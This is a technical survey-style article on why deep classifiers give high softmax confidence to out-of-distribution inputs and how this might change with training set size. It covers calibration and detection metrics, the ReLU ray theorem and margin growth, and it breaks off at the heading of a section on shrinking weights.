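# Confidence of deep classifiers on out-of-distribution inputs, and how it changes with training set size

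## What confidence on unfamiliar inputs means and how it is measured

A deep classifier is a neural network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. Confidence can be a good guide to how often the network is right on inputs that resemble its training data, but it is often a bad guide on inputs that don't. Many networks assign a probability close to 1 to one class even when an image belongs to none of them. There are theoretical reasons to expect a larger training set to reduce this overconfidence, and also reasons to expect the opposite.

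In a typical case, Dey, Xu and colleagues (*Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, 2022) fine-tuned a vision transformer (a current type of image network) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, including cats, ships and trucks. The network correctly classified 98% of CIFAR-10 photographs it had not seen in training. The researchers then ran it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. House numbers belong to none of the ten categories, but the network's average confidence in the category it picked was about 0.97.

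### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If a network that classifies images as cat, dog or truck produces the logits 2, 1 and −1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the confidence is the largest of these, 0.705. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.879 and tripling them raises it to 0.952, although the ranking of the classes stays the same. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many high-confidence errors to the fast-growing exponential,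 because small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a lot.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. If the image above is a cat, the loss is 0.35 with the original logits, 0.13 with doubled logits and 0.05 with tripled ones. The loss never reaches zero, so scaling up the logits of correctly classified examples always reduces it a little further. When the network is wrong, scaling can increase the loss. If the image is really a dog, tripling the logits raises the loss from 1.35 to 3.05. On data like the training data, these two effects can balance. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that the true probabilities give the best expected score (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). But the loss is computed only on training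 examples, so it does not increase when the network assigns a probability of 0.99 to "ship" for an image of a house number.

Softmax also has no output that means "none of these". Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of −8, −9 and −11, which might suggest a poor match to all three classes, give the same 0.705 for cat. The least confident output is an even split, one third each here or 0.1 each with ten classes, but that could equally mean that the image is a blurred animal that might be any of them.

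All this follows from the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A classifier of cats and dogs needs only the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that if an airplane has one of these features, the classifier may label it with high confidence, even though an airplane looks nothing like either animal.

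### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data, for example a photograph from the same collection that was not used in training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source, and it can differ in two ways. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines semantic shift as the case where the training and test data share no classes. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct label for a given input does not change, as when a network trained on photographs of dogs is tested on drawings of dogs.

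Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data but belong to no trained class, while far-OOD inputs share little with it. In *COOkeD* (2025), near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets also differ strongly in appearance. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) gives examples for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its near-OOD sets are ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O, whose labels differ from ImageNet's, and its far-OOD sets contain textures, handwritten digits and house numbers. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines far-OOD to mean that the regions ID and OOD inputs can occupy are more than a fixed distance apart.

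In practice, inputs vary by degree in how unfamiliar they are. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), researchers sorted the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a sister dataset of CIFAR-10, into ten groups by how close their names are in meaning to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The difficulty of telling each group from CIFAR-10 images changed gradually with distance in meaning.

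Whether an input counts as ID or OOD also depends on what the classifier is for. A driving system with no class for bicycles needs a warning when one appears. It may also need a warning at night, when every object belongs to a known class but performance is likely to drop. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as separate detection tasks. *COOkeD* counts known classes in an unusual style as ID, because the classifier ought to handle them. High confidence on a drawing of a dog may be justified if the classifier has a dog class, but a classifier trained on ten kinds of object has no correct label for a house number, so high confidence in any of them is unjustified. Inputs from outside all the trained classes are therefore a cleaner test of overconfidence.

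### Measures of confidence and measures of detection

Mean maximum confidence (MMC), the simplest measure, is the network's largest softmax probability for each input, averaged over a set of inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports that a residual network, a widely used image architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 had an MMC of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on images of house numbers. An MMC of 0.80 could come from confidence near 0.80 on every image, or from a mixture of values near 1 and much lower ones. MMC also doesn't define how much confidence is too much.

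Calibration provides that standard for ID inputs. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of predictions with confidence 0.9 are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a network makes 100 predictions at 0.9 and 80 are right, the error is 0.1. A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence is useful. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a model that always returned its overall accuracy as its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

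ECE needs correct labels, and a house number has no correct label among ten objects. Dey and colleagues get round this with Bayes' rule. The probability of a class given an input is proportional to two things: how common the class is, and how likely that class is to produce such an input. Away from the training data, they argue, there is no evidence that one class is likelier than another to produce the input, so that factor cancels and only the class frequency $P(y)$ remains. Their OOD calibration error (OCE) is the average distance between the network's confidence and the largest class frequency over $n$ OOD inputs:

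$$\text{OCE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\max_y \hat{P}(y \mid x_i) - \max_y P(y)\right|$$

With ten equally common classes, the justified confidence is 0.1. Confidence can't fall below 0.1 in that case, so OCE equals MMC minus 0.1. Dey and colleagues report an OCE of 0.87 for the vision transformer on house numbers, which gives an MMC of 0.97. With two classes, one of which makes up nine tenths of the data, a confidence of 0.9 on pure noise would count as zero error.

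The standard behind OCE is a disputable convention. The answer "ship" for a house number is always wrong, so by the ordinary meaning of calibration the justified confidence would be zero, which softmax cannot produce. For near-OOD inputs, the convention may be too strict. A wolf looks more like a dog than a truck, and it isn't obvious that a good classifier should give those two classes equal probability. The convention is easier to defend for far-OOD inputs, where it is hard to say why any class should be more probable than the others.

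Detection is a separate matter. A detector only has to sort inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, and the common way to build one is to set a threshold on confidence. Two measures describe how well this works:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random ID input has higher confidence than a random OOD input. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
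- The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR@95) starts from the threshold that 95% of ID inputs pass, and gives the share of OOD inputs that pass it too.

Hein and colleagues' residual network had an AUROC of 0.85 on house numbers, but its FPR@95 was 0.78. A filter that let through 95% of CIFAR-10 images would therefore also have let through 78% of the house numbers.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. Suppose two ID images get confidences of 0.99 and 0.98, and two OOD images get 0.93 and 0.91. AUROC is 1 because the ID image has the higher confidence in all four ID-OOD pairs, and a threshold of 0.95 separates the two groups perfectly. But the average OOD confidence is still 0.92, and with ten equally common classes OCE is 0.82. Anyone who reads a confidence of 0.93 on an OOD image as the chance that the prediction is right would be badly misled.

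Real networks come close to this. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed uniform random noise to a small network trained on MNIST handwritten digits and measured an AUROC of 99%, with a mean confidence of 83% on the noise. Dey and colleagues tested ODIN, a detection method that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input, on a network trained on house numbers. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD inputs, AUROC was 0.96 and OCE was 0.80.

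A good OOD detector need not be calibrated, as Dey and colleagues point out. They also argue that a well-calibrated model can detect OOD inputs, and conclude that calibration is harder than detection. But a well-calibrated model can reliably detect OOD inputs only when ID inputs are easy to label. Li and colleagues looked at ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes, on which a classifier should have low confidence. The AUROC for separating these from OOD images was only about 0.6. An ideal two-class model would give each class a probability of 0.5 on both an ambiguous ID image and random noise, so no confidence threshold could separate them.

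### What it would mean for the problem to grow with the data

Suppose someone trains the same network first on 1,000 images and then on 50,000, and reports that it became more overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. This could mean that its confidence on a fixed set of OOD images rose, and MMC or OCE on that set would show whether it did. It could also mean that the gap between ID and OOD confidence narrowed, making unfamiliar images harder to distinguish from familiar ones. AUROC or the difference between the ID and OOD MMCs would measure that change.

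A larger training set can improve OOD detection while making the probabilities on OOD inputs less accurate. If it raises mean confidence from 0.70 to 0.95 on ID images and from 0.50 to 0.65 on house numbers, the gap widens from 0.20 to 0.30, which probably improves detection. But the classifier is also more confident on house numbers, so its probabilities there are less accurate than before.

A third meaning is the share of all possible inputs on which confidence exceeds a threshold such as 0.95. A test set of house numbers covers too little of the input space to measure this share. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, the confidence of ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative input and the input itself otherwise, approaches 1 along almost every direction away from the origin. In an unbounded space, nearly all inputs therefore receive high confidence at any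 training set size. Comparing the share across training set sizes only makes sense inside a bounded region, such as the range of valid pixel values, and with a stated way of sampling from it.

In the simplest case, "more data" means more examples drawn from the same source, such as 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs instead of 5,000, with the same ten classes. Strictly speaking, a claim about training set size applies only to this case, where nothing but the sample size changes.

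Adding classes or sources to a training set changes more than its size. The lowest possible confidence is 0.01 for a network with 100 classes and 0.1 for a network with ten, so their MMCs are not directly comparable. Some inputs that used to be OOD may also belong to one of the new classes.

Broad pretraining means training a model on a large, general dataset before fine-tuning it on a specific task. Li and colleagues say this gives the model a wider range of features, some of which help separate ID from OOD inputs. But a pretrained model can still be highly confident on OOD inputs. The transformer that had an average confidence of 0.97 on images of house numbers was pretrained on ImageNet.

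A training set can also grow by adding examples labelled as unfamiliar. Outlier exposure adds a term to the loss that is smallest when the network assigns equal probability to every class on a chosen set of outside images. Another method adds a class for "anything else", though Li and colleagues found that this worked only when the outside examples in training were very similar to the OOD inputs at test time. Both methods train the network to have low confidence in the known classes on some unfamiliar inputs, which ordinary cross-entropy never does. A drop in OOD confidence after outlier exposure or pretraining is therefore weak evidence about the effect of sample size.

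### Two kinds of uncertainty

Arguments about sample size usually rely on a distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the labels or the measurements. For example, if half of all annotators would call a blurred photograph a cat and the other half a dog, collecting other photographs does not make it less ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data. Many different models fit a small training set about equally well, and they may disagree about a new input.

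The usual way to measure the disagreement is to train several networks, or to estimate a probability distribution over the weights $\Theta$ of one network, and then split the entropy $H$ of the average prediction to isolate the part due to disagreement. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable.

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big] + I(Y;\Theta)$$

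The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The second is the epistemic part, the mutual information between label and weights. Suppose two networks that classify images as cat or dog receive an image of a house number, and one puts 0.99 on cat while the other puts 0.99 on dog. Their average prediction is an even split with an entropy of 0.693 nats, of which 0.056 is aleatoric and 0.637 epistemic. If both networks had put 0.5 on each class, all 0.693 would be aleatoric. If both had put 0.99 on cat, the epistemic part would be zero, and this measure would not identify the house number as unfamiliar.

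Valdenegro-Toro writes that epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows and should be higher outside the training data than inside it. Li and colleagues argue that these expectations eventually conflict, because with unlimited in-distribution data the distribution over weights collapses to a point and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. A classifier trained on cats and dogs would then have no epistemic uncertainty about an airplane, even though an airplane belongs to neither class.

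## Proofs that ReLU networks become certain far from the data

The best-known theoretical explanation for overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs is a theorem about ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network's confidence approaches 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost every direction. The proof is short and uses only the network's geometry.

### How a ReLU network divides its input space

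A ReLU unit computes an affine function of its inputs (a weighted sum plus a constant) and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, each layer is affine, and so is the whole network.

For a network with one hidden layer, write $W_1, W_2$ for the weights, $b_1, b_2$ for the constants, and $\Sigma$ for a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The logits are then

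$$f(x) = W_2\,\Sigma\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = Vx + a$$

with $V = W_2 \Sigma W_1$ and $a = W_2 \Sigma b_1 + b_2$. More layers only make the product longer. The matrix $V$ has one row per class, and that row gives the rate at which the class's logit changes as the input moves.

A linear region is the set of inputs that share one on-off pattern of the hidden units. Each unit in the first layer switches at a flat boundary. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the units in the second layer also switch at flat boundaries, and the same holds for each later layer. Each hidden unit therefore restricts a region to one side of a flat boundary. This makes the region convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so it has finitely many regions. These regions cover an unbounded space, so some of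 them must extend to infinity.

A network with one input $x$ and two classes, A and B, is enough to show this. Suppose its two hidden units compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, x-5)$. The logit of A is 0.3 times the first unit's output, minus 0.2 times the second's, minus 1. The logit of B is always 0.

| Inputs | Units that are on | Logit of A | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ below 0 | neither | $-1$ | 0.73 in B throughout |
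| $x$ from 0 to 5 | the first | $0.3x - 1$ | falls from 0.73 in B to 0.5 near $x = 3.3$, then rises to 0.62 in A |
| $x$ above 5 | both | $0.1x$ | rises from 0.62 in A towards 1 |

There are three regions, because the second unit is never on while the first is off, and the two outer ones have no end.

Most convolutional networks are also piecewise affine. Convolutions, skip connections and average pooling are affine, and max pooling and leaky ReLU units are piecewise affine. Batch normalisation is affine after training, because it then only multiplies and shifts its inputs by fixed amounts.

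### Why confidence tends to 1 along a ray

As $\alpha$ grows, the points $\alpha x$ trace a ray from the origin through the input $x$. Hein and colleagues first show that this ray eventually enters one region and stays there. Because regions are convex, the segment between any two points in a region also lies in that region, so the ray cannot leave a region and return. There are finitely many regions, so the ray can change regions only finitely many times.

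The theorem assumes that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Then, for almost every $x$, some class $k$ has a softmax probability $p_k(\alpha x)$ that tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume. To see why the limit holds, look at the ray's final region. There the logit of class $r$ is $\alpha \langle v_r, x\rangle + a_r$, where $v_r$ is that class's row of $V$, so it is a straight line in $\alpha$. Let $k$ be the class whose line has the largest slope. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_k(\alpha x)}$ gives

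$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{r \neq k} e^{-\alpha \langle v_k - v_r,\, x\rangle + a_r - a_k}}$$

Since $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ is larger than every other $\langle v_r, x\rangle$, every exponent goes to minus infinity and every term in the sum goes to zero.

In the last row of the table, the gap between the two logits grows by 0.1 per unit of distance. At distance 10 the gap is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. At distance 50 the gap is 5 and the confidence is 0.993, and at distance 100 the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. This happens even with no training examples at those distances, because the slope at the edge of the last region continues unchanged.

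The zero-volume exceptions are rays on which two classes tie for the largest slope. Such a ray runs parallel to the boundary between the two classes, and confidence along it settles at a value below 1. The condition about identical rows excludes cases like the first row of the table, where both units are off, both rows of $V$ are zero, and confidence stays at 0.73 however far the input moves. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network having a region with identical rows, unless its output is constant there anyway. The condition is also stricter than the proof needs, since only a tie for the largest slope in a region that extends to infinity matters.

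### Why rescaling the output does not remove the limit

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 10$, the gap in the example grows by 0.01 per unit of distance instead of 0.1, so confidence reaches 0.993 at distance 500 instead of 50. Confidence still tends to 1 for any fixed $T$. Refusing to classify low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because inputs far from the data get high confidence.

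Methods that treat high confidence as a sign that an input is familiar, as most softmax-based detectors do, cannot identify such inputs. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique operating on the classifier's output can. That is slightly too strong, because a rule that rejected inputs with abnormally large logits would catch those far enough along any ray.

Softmax alone is not to blame. Hein and colleagues compare ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points. Every bump fades with distance, so far from the data all the logits approach 0 and softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. Each probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

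$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how narrow the bumps are and $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, a distance of about 2.6 is enough to bring every probability to within 0.01 of 0.1.

Confidence approaches 1 far from the data because the logits keep growing apart, so preventing this requires changing the network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose logit dominates far from the data, and *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines the classifier with a second network that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

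### What happens with several networks

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, studied whether averaging several networks avoids this certainty, since the networks could disagree far from the data. They scale a single feature of the input and hold the others fixed, as when one measurement in a patient's record takes an extreme value. The scaled input again ends up in one unbounded region. If the matrix $V$ for that region has no zero entries, and the entries in the scaled feature's column all differ, a single network's confidence tends to 1.

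Their main theorem covers any number of ReLU networks, each with its own regions, and requires only that none of the final matrices has a zero entry. It concerns four uncertainty scores:

- the largest softmax probability
- the variance of each class's probability across networks, averaged over the classes
- the entropy of the average prediction
- the mutual information between label and weights

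Each of them converges to a fixed value as the feature grows. Every network's probabilities converge along the ray, so anything computed from their average or spread converges too.

The theorem does not determine the fixed value, which depends on whether the networks agree. Suppose five networks each become certain far from the data. If all five predict "cat", the average confidence is 1 and the mutual information is 0, the same as for an easy photograph of a cat. If three predict "cat" and two predict "dog", the average confidence is 0.6 and the mutual information is 0.67 nats, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69, so a detector would easily flag the input. Ulmer and Cinà prove that uncertainty stops growing with distance, but they do not establish how its final level depends on disagreement between the networks. Their proof is therefore weaker than their conclusion that these methods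 cannot reliably detect OOD inputs.

Their plots suggest that the level varies. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, a single network, an ensemble and a network with dropout all had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ.

Bayesian neural networks replace the single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights, and their confidence far from the data approaches a limit below 1. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves this for two classes and a Gaussian distribution over the weights. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) explains why the limit can still be too high. In an outer region, the logit's mean and standard deviation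 both grow in proportion to distance, and the limiting confidence depends on their ratio. If both grow by 0.1 per unit of distance, the paper's approximation gives a limit of 0.83. If the standard deviation grows by only 0.02, the limit is 0.9997, which is practically no improvement.

### Random forests, other activations and normalisation

Models without logits can also be overconfident far from the training data. *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* (Dey, LeVine and colleagues, 2022) describes random forests, which average many decision trees, in much the same terms as ReLU networks. Each tree divides the input space into box-shaped cells and predicts the class frequencies among the training examples in each cell. The cells at the edge of the data extend outward without limit. If 19 of the 20 training examples in such a cell belong to class A, the tree gives A a probability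 of 0.95 for every input in that cell, however far it is from the data. A forest's confidence therefore stays constant as an input moves farther out through the outermost cells, rather than climbing towards 1 as a ReLU network's does, but it is already high if those cells contain mostly one class.

Networks with saturating activations, such as the sigmoid or tanh, behave more like forests. Each hidden unit's output is bounded, so the logits are bounded too, and confidence along a ray levels off below 1, though it can still be very high. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a sigmoid network to reproduce $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3, where the target never exceeds 9. Outside that range the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. This was a regression task, but in a classifier a gap of 20 between two logits would give a confidence about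 two billionths below 1.

Many modern networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A GELU unit grows linearly on one side and flattens to zero on the other. Rocha and colleagues' network had 64 hidden units, 34 with a positive input weight and 30 with a negative one, so some units kept growing whichever way the input moved. Of 15 networks they trained, 14 grew without limit in both directions. In the other, every input weight was positive and the output returned to a constant on the left, as in the first row of the table. Ulmer and Cinà had left open whether their results extend to GELU. These measurements make that plausible, but they come from one-dimensional regression with a single hidden layer.

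Layer normalisation makes more difference. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each input. The values 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as do 200, 400 and 600. If this step follows the first layer, scaling up an already large input has almost no effect, and confidence approaches a value that depends only on the input's direction.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a more general result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with a squared loss. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded over all inputs. Without one, the output of a ReLU network grows without limit for some training sets. They also trained small networks on a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the outputs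 of the networks without layer normalisation continued in a straight line, while those of the others soon levelled off.

The guarantee depends on how training selects the weights. Ziomek and colleagues also show that, among weight settings that fit the training data equally well, some can give arbitrarily large outputs even with layer normalisation. Even bounded outputs can produce high confidence. If the logits of two classes can differ by at most 5, confidence can still reach 0.993.

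Hein and colleagues' proof does not cover transformers, which are not piecewise affine because they use layer normalisation, GELU and attention, which multiplies quantities that depend on the input. For a language model, it is also unclear what the ray would be, since text consists of items from a fixed vocabulary. Ulmer and Cinà point out that arguments about limits don't apply to categorical features.

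Transformers can still be overconfident, as the one tested on house numbers was. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that training increases the size of their logits too. The theorem can't explain that transformer's confidence, so at least some overconfidence on unfamiliar images must have another cause.

### What the theorem leaves open

Even for ReLU networks, the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so an image can't move arbitrarily far from the origin. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, and they measured the smallest factor by which they had to multiply an image of uniform random noise to bring a trained network's confidence to 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials per network, the median factor was 1.5 for the network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1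 for house numbers. Adding noise images to the training data raised the factor for three of the four networks but did not remove the effect.

Most of the magnified inputs were no longer valid images. When the researchers clipped out-of-range pixel values to the nearest valid value, the networks were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images. This shows that the networks are overconfident on some valid inputs, but the theorem doesn't predict it, because the clipped images no longer lie on the ray. With a multiplier of 8.1, about 88% of the values in uniform noise exceed 1 and are clipped to 1, so the result is a nearly blank white image with dark specks.

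Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, raise a more basic objection. Multiplying an image by ten is an odd way to make it unfamiliar (is a very bright 7 no longer a 7?), and it may affect the network in the opposite way from a real unfamiliar image. If $z$ is the vector of features in the last hidden layer and $w_k$ the weights of class $k$, the logit of that class, ignoring the constant, is

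$$w_k^\top z = \|w_k\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. The length $\|z\|$ multiplies every logit, so longer feature vectors mean higher confidence. Magnifying the input makes $z$ longer. But training shapes the features to respond to whatever distinguishes the known classes, and an image of something else tends to contain less of it. In the networks Pearce and colleagues measured, OOD images tended to have shorter feature vectors, and these pointed less clearly towards any one class. Both tendencies lower confidence.

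Pearce and colleagues then tried to estimate how much extrapolation matters in ordinary image tests. They trained a residual network on each of five datasets in turn and used the other four as OOD inputs. An uncertainty score based on the softmax probabilities had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and one based on the density of training examples around $z$ had 92.6%. The density score can flag an image whose features lie beyond those of the training examples even when softmax is very confident, so they attribute the 4.2-point difference to extrapolation. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points below 100% to overlap, where an unfamiliar image has nearly the same features as a familiar one.

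The split is rough because it assumes that the density estimate is accurate, and because the 4.2 points also include the effect of ambiguous training images. It also divides up detection errors, so it doesn't measure how much of the confidence comes from extrapolation. Still, if it is even roughly right, the mechanism in the theorem explains less than half of the failures on these benchmarks.

The theorem also gives no distance at which confidence becomes high. If the gap between the logits grew by 0.001 per unit of distance instead of 0.1, confidence would reach 0.993 only at distance 5,000. Confidence also does not have to rise all the way along the ray. In the table, it falls between distances 0 and 3.3 before rising.

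In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how soon the linear behaviour begins. They trained ReLU networks on regression tasks and fitted straight lines to the predictions along rays outside the training range. Every fit had an $R^2$ above 0.99. For infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with a squared loss, they proved that the gap between the slope and its final value shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. Linear growth in the logits may therefore matter fairly close to the data. But the slope depends on the direction and the training data, and a classifier trained with cross-entropy may behave differently.

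The theorem concerns a network with fixed weights and does not depend on how they were trained. Provided the rows of $V$ differ, the limit of the confidence along the network's rays is 1 whether it was trained on 1,000 images, trained on 50,000, or left untrained with random weights. The theorem therefore cannot show that overconfidence grows with training set size. More data could still change the slopes in the outer regions, and with them the confidence at any given distance, but the geometry does not determine whether the slopes would become steeper or shallower.

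## What theory predicts when the training set grows

How steeply a network's logits rise outside its training data depends on its weights, and a larger training set can make those weights larger or smaller. More examples tend to leave a smaller gap between the classes and often come with more training steps, both of which enlarge the weights. But a small sample can make two overlapping classes look cleanly separated, which inflates the weights until more examples reveal the overlap. Bayesian models can also become more confident as data accumulate, because fewer plausible models remain that give different predictions for an unfamiliar input.

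### Why training keeps enlarging the weights

The clearest results concern linear classifiers with two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. For a classifier with weights $w$, the probability that an input $x$ belongs to class $+1$ is $\sigma(w^\top x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the same as a softmax over the logits $w^\top x$ and 0. A training set is linearly separable if some $w$ classifies every example correctly, meaning that $y\,w^\top x > 0$ for each input $x$ with label $y$.

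Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent never comes to rest on a separable training set. To come to rest, it would need a finite $w$ at which the gradient of the loss is zero. But a small move in the direction of any separating vector lowers the loss on every example at once, so the gradient is never zero and the weights grow without limit. After $t$ steps they are

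$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the shortest vector for which $y\,\hat{w}^\top x$ is at least 1 on every training example. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The growth is logarithmic because the loss on a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as its logit grows, and the gradient shrinks with it. Going from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 only doubles the first term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that late in training the weight vector mostly gets longer and changes direction only slowly.

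Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the length of the last layer's weight vector rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network became more confident in the mistakes it still made.

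The theorem also applies to the last layer of a network if its input features have stopped changing and separate the classes. Sample size doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects $\hat{w}$ and, in most training recipes, $t$.

### A narrower margin needs larger weights

The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. $\hat{w}$ points in the direction with the widest margin, and its length is one divided by that margin. Each new training example adds a constraint on $\hat{w}$, and adding constraints can never make the shortest solution shorter. So as long as the data stay separable, adding examples either narrows the margin or leaves it unchanged.

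Suppose inputs have a single feature, and training continues until every example has a logit of at least 2 on the correct side. If the examples nearest the decision boundary are at −4 and 4, a weight of 0.5 is enough, and an input at 5 has a logit of 2.5 and a confidence of 0.92. If examples are then added at −1 and 1, the weight has to be 2. The input at 5 now has a logit of 10 and a confidence of 0.99995, although none of the new examples is near it.

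With more than one feature, new examples also rotate the decision boundary, so the logit of a particular unfamiliar input may fall even though the weights have grown. A deep network can also change its features to spread the classes apart, which would widen the margin. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks need larger weights for larger training sets.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured this on MNIST digits. They trained five-layer ReLU networks on training sets of different sizes $m$. They stopped training once the correct logit exceeded every other logit by at least 10 on 99% of the training examples, so all the networks fitted their data about equally well. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$, which means it grew at least 2.5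 times with ten times as many examples. The product of the layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector) grew in proportion to $m$. Test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$ over the same range.

The distance also grew when Nagarajan and Kolter trained with a squared loss, which does not keep falling as the logits grow. The pull towards infinite weights therefore probably doesn't explain all of the growth. The product of spectral norms is an upper limit on how steeply a ReLU network's logits can rise, but the actual slope in a given direction can be much gentler. These measurements are consistent with steeper slopes outside the data but don't establish them. Nagarajan and Kolter did not measure confidence on unfamiliar inputs. They also updated the weights after every example, and the error bounds they computed from these norms behaved better with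 larger batches.

### More examples often mean more updates

Most training recipes fix the number of epochs. With batches of 100 and 100 epochs, a training set of 1,000 examples gives 1,000 updates and one of 50,000 gives 50,000. In Soudry and colleagues' formula, this makes $\log t$ 1.57 times as large for the larger set. A logit gap of 3 then becomes 4.7 even if $\hat{w}$ stays the same, which raises the confidence from 0.953 to 0.991.

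This effect comes from longer training, and an experimenter can remove it by fixing the number of updates instead. But then the network passes through the small set 5,000 times and the large one only 100 times, which gives it far more opportunity to memorise the small one. A third option is to train every network to the same logit gap, as Nagarajan and Kolter did, and let the number of updates vary. None of the three is obviously the correct comparison, and they could lead to different conclusions about whether confidence on unfamiliar inputs rises with sample size.

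### When a larger sample shrinks the weights

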